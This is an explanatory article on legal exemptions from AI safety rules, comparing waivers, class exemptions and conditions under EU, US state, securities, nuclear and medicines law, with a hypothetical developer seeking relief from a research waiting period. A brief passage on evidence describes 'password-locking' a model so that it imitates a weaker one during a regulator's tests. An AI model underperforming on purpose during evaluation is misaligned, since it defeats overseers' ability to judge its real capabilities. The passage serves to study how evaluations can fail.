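# Exemptions from AI safety rules and the conditions attached to them

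## What an exemption from an AI safety rule is

An exemption from an AI safety rule legally frees a developer, a model or an activity from a rule that would otherwise apply to it. Regulators of securities, aircraft and medicines have granted exemptions for decades, usually with conditions. AI law is newer and has fewer exemptions, but exemptions with conditions already appear in both existing and proposed AI laws.

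One of those proposals, dated 30 November 2026, came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five principles for a law on frontier developers, the companies, including Anthropic, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. One principle is a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to make future ones more capable, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes and criticizes this commitment, which is to keep the new model away from "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". That wording doesn't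 cover safety research, so Anthropic's staff may use the model for it from the first day.

If a legislature wrote this into law, the rule would be the wait, and the exemption would be the freedom to start safety work before the wait is over. The conditions would be whatever a developer must do to keep that freedom, such as logging each use of the model or letting an auditor inspect the work. Anthropic's commitment, as Häggström quotes it, has no such conditions. *How to pace the US frontier*, a rival proposal from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, contains a stricter rule. For any AI research and development, companies could use only models whose training ended at least nine months earlier. The group writes that there would ideally be exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring. It suggests that one way to police the safety research exception is to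 limit that research to a set share of the company's computing power and require the company to publish what it does there. This exemption would be conditional, meaning that it lasts only while its holder meets stated duties, so a company that stopped publishing would have to go back to using models at least nine months old.

An exemption is also worth more when the wait it lifts is longer. Häggström thinks a 14-day wait will hardly slow Anthropic down, and if he is right, an exemption from it hardly matters either. Nine months without the best model is a real handicap, so an exemption from that would be valuable, and developers would be more tempted to label ordinary development work as safety work.

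### The AI safety rules in December 2026

Neither waiting period is law. The rules that do bind developers come from the European Union and a few US states.

The EU AI Act, published in July 2024, sorts AI systems by the risk they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. It applies in stages and will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Its first bans, on practices such as social scoring, have applied since February 2025. Providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Developers that use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model have further safety duties, which most of the large ones meet by signing a code of practice on model evaluation, security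 and incident reporting. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or rates borrowers, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028, as The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. The Omnibus also added a ban, in effect since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026).

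California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises it for laboratory staff. The act covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations, and it places heavier duties on those whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous year. Every covered developer must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The larger developers must also publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risk, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use in-house.

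New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to California's law, but with more detailed frameworks and a deadline of 72 hours, rather than 15 days, for reporting incidents.

Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, includes the state law in his survey of the US rules from November 2026.

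The federal government has so far relied on voluntary arrangements. Tam names two: a framework under which government evaluators test models for cybersecurity risks, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He also notes several bipartisan bills in Congress that would require audits, incident reports and evaluations before release, none of which had become law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would go further by imposing a duty of care on AI firms, letting Washington stop a model's release, and overriding state AI laws.

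### The forms an exemption takes

The form that looks mildest is the *scope exclusion*, a limit in the law itself that leaves out a class of persons or models without anyone having to apply for it or grant it. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A developer that has stayed below 10^26 operations has no obligations under SB 53. The wording of Anthropic's 14-day commitment likewise leaves out safety research. Strictly speaking, a scope exclusion is not an exemption, because the rule never applied. Lawyers and lobbyists often treat the two as interchangeable, but they differ in practice because a scope exclusion gives the regulator no opportunity to ask for something in return.

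A *class exemption* releases everyone who fits a description from a rule that covers them. Developers that have signed the EU code of practice must normally bring in independent external evaluators for each new model, but Kodama and Chen note that they need not do so for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the code's definition. How far such an exemption reaches depends heavily on how narrowly the drafters wrote the description.

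A *waiver* is an exemption that a regulator grants to one named applicant. In the EU, for example, a company that trains a model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations must meet the AI Act's safety requirements unless the European AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, releases it from them.

A *temporary derogation* suspends a rule for some firms for a set period while the rule already binds others. The AI Act's duty to mark synthetic content in machine-readable form began on 2 August 2026. Providers whose generative systems were on the market before that date had a grace period, now over, that ran until 2 December. A provider that launched in September had to comply from launch.

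A *postponed start date* delays the whole rule for everyone. The Omnibus did this to the high-risk duties, and its recitals explain that both the technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise the regime were late. The Legal 500 points out that the legislators chose fixed dates instead of tying them to the publication of the standards, so firms should not count on another extension. According to the same article, a high-risk system that reaches the market before the new date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards (systems for public authorities have their own rule). The delay can therefore become a lasting exemption for any product that launches during it and then stays much the same.

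The last form is the *no-action letter*, in which a regulator's staff state that they will not recommend enforcement against a firm if it does what it has described. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees American securities markets, have long written such letters to companies unsure whether a plan would break the rules. The letter gives a company reassurance but no legal right. The rule remains in force, the staff can change their minds, and courts and private plaintiffs can disagree with them.

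### What the firm goes back to

Every exemption is an exception to a *default rule*, which is what the law requires of a firm that has no exemption or whose exemption has ended. The default rule largely determines how much a regulator can ask for in return for an exemption. A developer will accept demanding conditions to avoid a burdensome rule, but will not accept even light ones if the rule is easy to follow.

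The EU code of practice illustrates this mechanism, although signing it is a way to comply with the AI Act, not an exemption. A company may decline to sign, as Meta did, but it must then show by other adequate means that it meets the Act. According to the Commission's guidelines, it may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it complies. This extra work gives companies a reason to sign.

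The effect of an exemption depends heavily on whether the default rule is a ban or a duty to report. An exemption from a ban permits the activity. Without it the developer must stop, so the regulator can ask for a lot in exchange, including information that no general law requires the developer to hand over. If the developer breaks a condition, the regulator can withdraw the exemption, which makes the activity unlawful again. The waiting period is a short ban of this kind.

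An exemption from a reporting duty works in almost the opposite way. The activity was already lawful, and the exemption reduces the developer's paperwork and exposure. The regulator gives up information, often the information it would need to check whether the developer is meeting the conditions. If California excused a company from reporting incidents on condition that it had no serious ones, the state would have trouble finding out that the condition had been broken. Threatening to withdraw the exemption is also a weak deterrent, since withdrawal only restores the reporting duty.

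California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act consist largely of publication and reporting duties, so the two states have little to offer developers in exchange for accepting conditions. SB 53 already allows some flexibility without negotiation. A large developer must send the state a summary of its in-house risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing. If Congress let the federal government block model releases, a permit to release a model would be worth far more to a developer than relief from any of these filings.

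The EU's newest bans mix the two approaches. An image generator not designed to produce intimate material can still fall under the ban if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks adequate safeguards against it. In effect, the legislators wrote a safeguards condition into the scope of the ban. William Fry's lawyers read the recitals to mean that contractual terms of use are a poor defence on their own, so a provider that wants to stay outside the ban will also need technical measures.

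### Why grant exemptions at all

The oldest argument for exemptions is that legislators write rules in advance, using crude measures that catch cases nobody was worried about. A count of arithmetic operations, for example, is only a proxy for dangerous capability, so a model may pass 10^25 operations without being dangerous. A waiver lets the regulator correct the mistake without rewriting the law. The EU's missing standards are a related problem, since a firm can hardly be blamed for failing to follow technical specifications that do not exist yet.

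Regulators also need evidence, because they seldom know in advance what a new rule will do. A limited exemption lets them watch a few firms operate under different terms. Regulatory sandboxes, supervised programmes in which firms test products for a limited time, are based on this idea. The AI Futures Project proposes something similar for its rule on safety computing. The compulsory share would start at about 5 per cent, low enough to do no harm if companies wasted or misused all of it. The project would then adjust the publication terms until they seemed to work before raising the share to perhaps 25 per cent.

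A further argument for exemptions, probably the strongest for frontier AI, is that compliance can block safety work, because researchers use the regulated models to do it. A strict waiting period would keep the newest model from researchers who want to study its flaws or use it to monitor other systems. Conditions attached to an exemption can have the same effect. The AI Futures Project concedes that if companies had to publish everything from their safety experiments, they might not use their real production code in them, and would then learn less. It proposes another exemption, under which outside auditors could let researchers withhold particular details case by case, provided they still disclosed any advance in capabilities.

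The first objection is that companies can use exemptions as loopholes. According to the AI Futures Project, most AI research mixes safety with capability, and the company always knows more about its own work than the regulator does. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, is both safety and capability research. The group likes the idea of exempting safety research from its nine-month rule, but would drop the exemption if it proved too complicated or too easy to exploit. Research exclusions are open to similar abuse when the law does not define where research ends, because a company can keep calling a model experimental while its own engineers rely on it every day.

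Favouritism is a risk wherever an official decides case by case. The AI Futures Project observes that if a proposal rests on assessors' judgements of each company's risk, a government could use those judgements to punish a company it dislikes. A flat limit on everyone's computing power can't be used this way, and a bribe to ignore a breach of it is easier to detect. The same reasoning applies to waivers. Exemptions for a whole class can also distort competition, even when officials act in good faith. The voluntary federal testing framework of August 2026 asks developers of closed models for 30 days' early access and leaves out open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Park objects in *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review* that this puts developers of closed models at a structural disadvantage and leaves the open ones unmonitored.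 The objection about competition seems overstated while the framework is voluntary, but it would be serious if Congress made the testing compulsory.

The possibility of relief also gives firms a reason to spend money on lobbying to get it and keep it, and legislators may find relief easier to grant than a proper reform. Raposo (2026) makes the second point about the Omnibus in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. She believes the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, so she doesn't object to lighter duties as such, but she argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". If she is right, firms will face the same badly fitting rule in December 2027.

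Nearly all of the arguments on both sides are about incentives, because few AI exemptions have run long enough to leave a record. Whether an exemption proves useful or becomes a loophole depends mostly on its terms. These include who decides and on what proof, what the holder must disclose, how much it may do under the exemption and for how long, and what happens if it breaks a condition. A law with a waiting period and an exemption for safety work would need to settle all of these. Somebody would have to judge which experiments count as safety work, and to find out and be able to act if a company used the exemption to build its next model.

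## Who can grant an exemption and what the applicant must show

A legislature that lets a regulator grant exemptions case by case has to decide what an applicant must prove, who else gets a say, and whether a court can overturn the regulator's decision. The laws on securities, nuclear plants and medicines differ considerably on these points.

### From the legal power to the courts

A regulator can waive only what the legislature lets it waive. Section 36 of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1996, gives the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) an unusually wide power. Under that section, titled *General exemptive authority* in the U.S. Code, the SEC may exempt any person, security or transaction, or a whole class of them, from nearly every provision of the Act, with or without conditions. It can do so through a general rule or an order for a single applicant. Section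 28 of the Securities Act of 1933, which governs the sale of new securities, is also titled *General exemptive authority* in the U.S. Code and sets the same test. But it mentions only rules and regulations, so a company that wants relief under it needs the SEC to write a rule for everyone in its position. An AI law modelled on section 28 would produce class exemptions, while one modelled on section 36 could also produce waivers for named developers, as would the SANDBOX Act, a US Senate bill under which AI firms could apply for relief from federal rules.

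The U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* requires two decisions. The Secretary of Health and Human Services must first declare that circumstances justify emergency authorisations. This declaration must rest on a finding by the health, homeland security or defence department that there is an actual or potential emergency, or a serious threat. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which acts for the Secretary, can authorise an unapproved product only after that declaration, however good the manufacturer's data.

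The EU AI Act gives one of its exemption powers to national authorities and another to the European Commission. Under Article 46, the authority that polices products on a country's market can allow a specific high-risk system to be sold or used there before it has passed its conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added Article 2(13), which lets the Commission make exemptions through delegated acts. These are a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block.

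Some exemptions do not require official approval. The Omnibus also lets providers process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias in an AI system. The provider decides whether the processing meets this test, but must record why other data would not be enough. It has to prove that the processing was necessary only if an authority later asks.

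Where an official decides, the applicant usually starts the process. The SEC's *Commission Procedures for Filing Applications for Orders for Exemptive Relief* (1998) asks for a letter that gives the grounds for relief, the expected benefits for investors, any conditions the applicant thinks would protect them, and the relevant precedents. The SEC refuses to consider hypothetical or anonymous requests. Asking applicants to propose conditions saves the agency work, but it also lets them set the starting point for negotiations.

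Precedent can shorten the process. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an investment company can ask for expedited review if the SEC has granted two substantially identical applications within the previous three years. An AI regulator should be wary of copying this rule because AI changes a lot in three years. An exemption that was safe for an earlier model may be unsafe for a much more capable one, even if the two applications are worded the same.

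The applicant normally bears the *burden of proof*, so it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The burden can shift once the regulator has given permission. US securities law once required the SEC's permission to trade a security on an exchange where its issuer had not listed it. The applicant had to show that the trading would be consistent with orderly markets and investor protection. Once the SEC had given permission, an objector who wanted to stop the trading had to prove that stopping it was necessary or appropriate. An AI regulator that grants an exemption without an end date could likewise have to prove that a model is dangerous, when the developer holds most of the evidence.

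Outsiders often have little chance to comment. The SEC can choose whether to publish a notice of an application and whether to hold a hearing. If it publishes a notice, it must wait at least 25 days before acting. The law on emergency medicines requires publication only after the decision. Comment seems more valuable for frontier AI than for most products, because independent researchers may know of failures that the developer missed or left out. Developers would object, with some reason, to publishing details of a dangerous capability, but a regulator could publish the request and the proposed conditions and keep the test details confidential.

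An agency can be required to explain a decision even when courts have little power to review it. Under the US law on emergency medicines, the health secretary must promptly publish each authorisation with an explanation, but the same law declares these decisions "committed to agency discretion", which largely prevents courts from reviewing their merits. For most other exemptions, a US court can set aside a decision that is arbitrary or beyond the agency's power if someone with a concrete injury sues. A company that was refused an exemption can easily show such an injury, but people who face a slightly higher risk because the regulator granted one often can't. A cautious official therefore has more reason to fear a lawsuit over a refusal than over a grant. The SEC has some protection from lawsuits over refusals because Congress allowed it to decline to consider an application at all.

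### What the legal tests require

The securities test is the loosest. According to the SEC's *Exchange Act Exemptive Applications* (2021), the agency must find that an exemption is "necessary or appropriate in the public interest" and consistent with the protection of investors. Neither finding requires a number, and the text does not require that investors be as well protected as they would be under the rule, so the SEC can accept some loss of protection if it thinks the public gains enough. Such a test lets an expert agency deal with cases that Congress did not foresee, but it gives applicants little guidance on what will succeed.

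The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies a more structured test to reactor licensing. An exemption, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Specific exemptions*, must be lawful, must be consistent with national defence and security, and must not present "an undue risk to the public health and safety". The applicant also needs at least one of six kinds of special circumstances:

- The rule conflicts with another of the regulator's requirements.
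- Applying the rule would not serve its purpose, or is not necessary to achieve it.
- Compliance would cost significantly more than the regulator expected when it adopted the rule, or more than similar firms have to pay.
- The exemption would bring a safety benefit that makes up for any loss of safety.
- The relief is only temporary, and the applicant has tried in good faith to comply.
- Some other important circumstance exists that the regulator did not consider when it adopted the rule.

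If an application rests on the last ground alone, the agency's staff must consult the commissioners before granting it. This is a sensible precaution, because an open-ended ground is the easiest to abuse. The regulator kept the test in its newer Part 53, where the Code of Federal Regulations' *Specific exemptions*, as of May 2026, combines no undue risk with special circumstances. "No undue risk" doesn't require zero risk or the same risk as a compliant plant, so an exempted plant may be somewhat less safe.

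The nuclear rules have a separate exemption for work that starts before a construction permit is issued. The regulator weighs the environmental harm, whether it is reversible, whether the work would rule out alternatives later, and the cost of delay. Granting the exemption doesn't commit the regulator to granting the permit. Whether harm is reversible is also a useful question for AI, because a developer can stop an internal experiment but can't recall an open-weight model once others have downloaded it.

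In an emergency, the FDA can authorise a medicine on weaker evidence than usual. *FDA Emergency Use Authorization* (Food and Drug Law Institute, 2021) contrasts the emergency test with the strict standard of safety and efficacy for ordinary approvals. The FDA need only conclude that it is reasonable to believe the product "may be effective", and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. The statute also requires that there be no adequate, approved and available alternative. As far as practicable, the authorisation must include conditions on monitoring and reporting harmful effects, so some of the missing evidence is collected after people have started using the product.

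This low threshold let the FDA act quickly in the pandemic. Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) count more than 400 authorisations related to COVID-19 between February 2020 and early March 2021, covering ventilators, tests, drugs and vaccines. The type of supporting evidence varied by product. An exceptional route can therefore come into heavy use quickly, though the count alone doesn't show whether the FDA chose well.

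Article 46 of the AI Act also addresses urgent need, but its exemption is much narrower. The national authority must find exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life and health, and conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements. The authorisation temporarily lets the provider go ahead without a certificate while it completes the assessment. Other member states and the Commission have 15 days to object. In the most urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system and apply afterwards, but they must stop and discard its outputs if authorisation is refused. The Omnibus left Article 46 unchanged but postponed the high-risk duties, so the article will have little practical use before December 2027.

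Article 2(13) concerns AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The Commission can limit particular AI Act duties, including those on risk management, data quality and human oversight, where the product law gives equal or higher protection on the same point. According to recital 5, the aim is to cut duplication, and the limit must not lower the overall protection that the AI Act provides. A provider can't apply for this relief. The Commission compares the two laws and grants relief to whole groups of systems, so no company has to prove anything about its own product.

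The Commission must adopt the delegated acts by 2 August 2027, and nobody gets relief under Article 2(13) until one is in force. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to each act, and either can extend the period by another three. If the Commission adopted and notified an act on the last permitted day, the act could enter into force by early February 2028, about six months before the duties for these products begin.

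All of these tests draw on three ideas. An *equal safety* test is met if the exempted activity would be at least as safe as compliance. A *net benefit* test allows extra risk if the public gains enough in return. A *hardship* test is met if the rule burdens the applicant unfairly or in a way that was never intended.

| Law | Who decides | What the decision-maker must find | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
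| Securities Act s. 28 and Exchange Act s. 36 | SEC | Public interest, consistent with investor protection | Net benefit |
| Nuclear rule 50.12 | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | No undue risk, plus a special circumstance | Any of the three, above a minimum level of safety |
| Emergency medicines | Health secretary, through the FDA | Product may work, benefits outweigh risks, no adequate alternative | Net benefit |
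| AI Act Art. 46 | National authority | Exceptional public need, and the system meets the requirements | Equal safety, with proof of need |
| AI Act Art. 2(13) | European Commission | Another EU law protects people at least as well | Equal safety |

US vehicle law, by comparison, offers manufacturers separate exemption routes for hardship and for equal safety. This makes it harder for a regulator to pass off a favour to a struggling company as a safety decision, because it has to name the ground for the exemption.

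### One applicant under each test

Suppose a developer called Tarnbrook faces a 90-day ban on using its new frontier model for AI research. Its older model, already on sale, writes working malware when asked in a certain style, and the engineers can't find the cause. In tests the ban permits, the new model traced 14 of 20 flaws engineers had planted in practice systems, while the best model Tarnbrook may already use traced 6. Tarnbrook asks to run the new model on the problem for 30 days, on machines with no network connection, with an outside auditor reading the logs. It adds that waiting would cost it $40 million in sales.

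Tarnbrook would probably fail a strict equal safety test. A model that sits unused for 90 days does almost no harm, so almost any use of it is riskier than compliance. Tarnbrook could reply that a fair comparison includes the malware its older model will help write in the meantime. This argument is reasonable, but it turns the equal safety test into a net benefit test. Legislators who want an equal safety test therefore need to specify which risks count on each side of the comparison.

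The two EU tests would give different results. A regulator with a power like Article 2(13) would ignore Tarnbrook's figures and look for another law that protects the public equally well, perhaps one that makes defence contractors isolate their machines and admit inspectors. If it found one, it could lift the ban for every developer under that law. Otherwise Tarnbrook would have no grounds for an exemption. A power like Article 46 would help only if the 90 days were meant to give an evaluator time to finish a report. The authority could then let Tarnbrook start early, but only if it had already concluded that the model met the safety requirements.

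A net benefit test suits Tarnbrook much better. Finding 14 flaws out of 20 is thin evidence, but it is probably enough to show that the new model "may be effective", and the public would gain from a repair. But the medicines law also requires that no adequate alternative exist, and Tarnbrook could instead stop selling the older model. A regulator would be right to insist on this unless withdrawal would do harm, for instance if hospitals depend on the model. The securities test has no such requirement, so the SEC's counterpart for AI could grant the request more easily, or decline to consider it.

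Tarnbrook's $40 million would do little to justify an exemption under a hardship test modelled on the nuclear rule, because every developer has to wait 90 days and the legislature knew that waiting would cost money. Tarnbrook would have a stronger case if the wait ended only when a government evaluator signed off and the evaluator was four months late. It would then face a cost that nobody had planned for, and could ask for temporary relief after a good-faith effort to comply. A hardship test also needs a minimum level of safety, because the same reasoning would help a developer whose model had no public benefit.

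Tarnbrook's best ground for an exemption may be the nuclear rule's second circumstance, that applying the rule would not serve its purpose. If legislators adopted the ban to slow AI systems that build their successors, repairing an old model falls outside that purpose. Tarnbrook would still have to show that its plan presents no undue risk.

### Why equal safety is hard to prove for a frontier model

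Whichever ground it chose, Tarnbrook would need evidence about risk, and that evidence is poor for frontier models. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes licensing frontier models the way the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, contrasts them with older industries. The FAA can cap the expected number of casualties from certain hazards of a commercial space launch at 0.0001, and the FDA has a century of data about harm from drugs. Salvador found no reliable method for putting probabilities on most risks from frontier AI, especially large-scale future ones, because the field has little experience of such harms, researchers understand the models poorly, and both the models and their uses change quickly.

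Laboratories and governments have tested many more models since 2024, but the number of tests limits how low a failure rate testing alone can establish. If a model completes *n* independent tests without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate *p* at 95 per cent confidence satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*. For Tarnbrook's model, 300 tests without a failure would show only that it fails less than about once in 100 tasks. If it then performed 10,000 tasks in its 30 days, as many as 100 failures would still be consistent with the test results. Lowering the limit to one failure in 10,000 tasks would take about 30,000 tests without a failure.

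Even this calculation favors the applicant, because it assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. Salvador points out that developers can "password-lock" a model so that it imitates a weaker one until someone enters the password, so a regulator could unknowingly test something less capable than what the company runs. Also, no ordinary set of tests will contain the rarest and worst outcomes.

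The equal safety test makes these problems worse, because the applicant has to estimate the risk both with and without the exemption and show that the exemption would not increase it. If both estimates are uncertain by a factor of ten, nobody can show this. A regulator that applied the test honestly would refuse nearly every request concerning a frontier model, including requests that would make people safer.

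One reply is that an applicant can show that specific safeguards are in place instead of proving an overall level of risk. In Salvador's scheme, the regulator lists requirements for a model, and the developer plans experiments to show that it meets each one. Tarnbrook could show that its machines have no outside connection, that only named staff can reach the model, that the logs are complete, and that the auditor can shut the work down. An inspector can check each of these without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. Salvador also cites proposals to require developers to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", provided the remaining risk is below a clearly unacceptable level.

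This reply is persuasive, and it fits the nuclear test better than it fits a strict equal safety test, but it doesn't remove the need for judgement. Somebody must decide whether the list is complete, which Salvador counts among the main unsolved problems, and deciding that a risk is below an unacceptable level requires at least a rough estimate of it. Safeguards are also easier to list for a small experiment on isolated machines than for a model that millions of people use in ways nobody planned. This kind of proof therefore suits an exemption for internal safety research better than one for a public release.

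Legislators could make the test whether the applicant's safeguards protect people at least as well as those the rule would require. Article 2(13) already makes a similar comparison between the protections of two laws. The regulator would still depend on the applicant's honesty. Salvador gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX. In 2014 Boeing persuaded the FAA to exempt the aircraft from one requirement, and during certification it concealed what it knew about unsafe systems. Salvador suggests that an AI regulator take part in experiments from start to finish and repeat a random or secret sample of the company's tests. A regulator could agree to an exemption only if the company gives it that access.

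## Disclosure conditions and the securities model

A regulator that can't measure a risk can still make a company disclose what it knows about that risk. US securities law relies on this method. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company that wants to sell shares or bonds must register the offer with the SEC unless an exemption applies. The registration statement describes the company's business, finances, managers and main risks, and buyers can sue if it contains a material falsehood. SEC staff review the disclosure but don't judge whether the investment is a good one, so a company may sell shares in a business that is likely to fail as long as it describes the business honestly.

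Registering a securities offering costs a company a lot in legal and accounting fees, and the company must then keep publishing annual and quarterly reports. An exemption spares it some or all of this. In return, the company usually accepts limits on who may buy, how much it may raise or how soon buyers may resell. Exempt sellers may disclose less than registered ones, but the rules against fraud still apply to them.

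### The main exemptions and their terms

These are the main terms in December 2026. Unlike the others, the last row covers companies that register but then report less.

| Exemption | What it waives | Who may buy | Ceiling | Disclosure owed | Resale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation D, Rule 506(b) | Registration | Accredited investors and up to 35 others able to judge the risks; no advertising | None | Short notice to the SEC; business and financial information if any buyer is not accredited | After six months or a year |
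| Regulation D, Rule 506(c) | Registration | Accredited investors only, after the company has checked their status; advertising allowed | None | Short notice to the SEC | After six months or a year |
| Regulation A, Tier 1 | Full registration | Anyone | $20 million in 12 months | Offering circular that SEC staff review | Mostly free |
| Regulation A, Tier 2 | Full registration | Anyone, usually with a limit on each non-accredited buyer | $75 million in 12 months | Reviewed circular with audited accounts, then annual and half-yearly reports | Mostly free |
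| Regulation Crowdfunding | Registration | Anyone, through a registered broker or portal, with a limit on each non-accredited buyer | $5 million in 12 months | Short offering document with accounts, then annual reports | After a year, with some exceptions |
| Rule 144A | Registration of a resale | Institutions that generally hold at least $100 million in securities | None | Basic information on request, if the company doesn't report publicly | To similar institutions, or under another exemption |
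| Emerging growth company | Part of the reporting duties, for up to five years | Anyone | None on sales; annual revenue under $1.235 billion | Registered prospectus and regular reports, with less detail | Mostly free |

Rule 506, the main route for private placements, requires very little disclosure because most buyers are *accredited investors*. Individuals generally qualify with an income of $200,000, or $300,000 jointly with a spouse, or a net worth over $1 million, according to The Legal 500's *SEC Proposes Rule Changes And Seeks Comments On Additional Accredited Investor Pathways* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Proposed Expansions To The Accredited Investor Definition For Natural Persons* (2026) quotes the SEC's reasoning that registration is unnecessary for people who are financially sophisticated, can bear a loss or can "fend for themselves". An investor with a lot of money to invest can refuse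 to buy until the company answers her questions, so the law doesn't prescribe what the company must tell her.

Wealth is a crude measure of sophistication. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, has asked why the law should bar a finance professor who earns $100,000 while presuming that people who inherit money are more sophisticated. In September the SEC proposed to accept several professional qualifications and a new exam as alternatives to wealth.

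Regulation A and crowdfunding let ordinary people invest, so they require more disclosure and cap the amount raised. The cap limits investors' total losses, because shareholders can't lose more than they paid. If a company raises $5 million through crowdfunding and then fails, its crowdfunding investors lose at most $5 million between them. But a company that needs $8 million can't raise it all through crowdfunding in one year. Mark Uyeda, an SEC commissioner, has asked whether the cap protects investors or merely forces growing companies to pay for several rounds of fundraising, according to Gesmer Updegrove's *SEC Commissioner Uyeda Raises Prospect Of $20 Million Crowdfunding Limit* (2026). The $20 million limit he discussed is only a recommendation from a small business forum.

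Rule 144A lets large institutions trade unregistered securities with each other. A company can sell a bond issue privately to an investment bank, which resells it to institutions almost at once, and no SEC official reviews the terms. If the company doesn't publish reports, buyers can ask it for a brief description of its business and its recent accounts. The rule is based on the assumption that a pension fund or an insurer will know what else to ask.

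Congress created the lighter regime for *emerging growth companies* in 2012 to ease smaller companies into the public markets. These companies can provide fewer years of accounts and less detail on executive pay, and they don't need an auditor to attest to their internal financial controls. In May 2026 the SEC proposed extending similar relief to many more companies. The full requirements would apply only to companies with five years of public reporting and at least $2 billion of publicly held shares, up from $700 million. The SEC estimates that about 81 per cent of reporting companies would qualify for lighter duties, though these account for only 6.5 per cent of the market by value of public shares, according to Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal*.

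Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objects that Congress designed the emerging growth regime as a temporary on-ramp and that the SEC's proposal would make it the permanent default. This is a good objection to any exemption that covers most of those its rule was written for. The SEC would reply that most of investors' money stays under the full rules. The proposal is still pending, and A&O Shearman expects final rules on the more advanced projects in early 2027 (*The SEC’s Public Company Agenda*, 2026).

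### What the exemptions have produced

Companies raise more money under exemptions than through registered offers. In the release for its 2020 reform of private offerings, the SEC estimated that exempt offers raised about $2.7 trillion in 2019, against $1.2 trillion for registered ones. Rule 506(b) accounted for roughly $1.5 trillion, much of it for investment funds, while Regulation A raised about $1 billion and crowdfunding $62 million. Part of the gap exists because Regulation A and crowdfunding offers had lower ceilings at the time and are used by small companies. Even so, companies that could choose their exemption overwhelmingly chose the one that requires very little disclosure. AI developers would probably do the same, so a demanding disclosure condition will achieve little if the same law also offers an easier exemption.

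The 2012 reforms give better evidence of what happens when a company discloses less. *The JOBS Act and IPO Volume* (Dambra, Field and Gustafson, 2015) compared the number of companies going public before and after the law, adjusting for market conditions, and estimated that the law led to 21 more listings a year, an increase of 25 per cent. The growth was strongest among biotechnology and pharmaceutical firms, which have valuable secrets to protect and often used a provision that let them file their first drafts confidentially.

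Investors seem to have paid less for shares because of the missing information. Chaplinsky, Hanley and Moon (2017), in *The JOBS Act and the Costs of Going Public*, studied 312 emerging growth companies that filed to go public between April 2012 and April 2015. They found no savings in accounting, legal or underwriting fees, but the companies' shares were more *underpriced*, meaning that they rose further above the offer price on the first day of trading. The companies therefore received less than the market thought the shares were worth. Both studies rely on comparisons around a single change in the law, so other changes in those years may have affected the results.

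In 1964 Congress made the opposite change, extending disclosure duties to large companies whose shares traded outside the exchanges. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) compared the most affected companies with similar listed companies that already had to disclose. Between the law's proposal and the date it took effect, the affected companies' shares outperformed the others by 11.5 to 22.1 per cent. Investors apparently thought the disclosure was worth much more than it cost.

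None of these studies measures fraud, and fraud in private placements is hard to study. A company that uses Rule 506 files a short notice, Form D, which doesn't record what later happens to investors' money. The SEC reports no evidence that its 2020 expansion of the accredited investor category has created investor protection concerns, according to National Law Review's *SEC Considers Expansions to the Definition of Accredited Investor*. This is mildly reassuring at best, because nobody systematically collects data on losses. An AI exemption could avoid this problem by requiring a report on results from the start.

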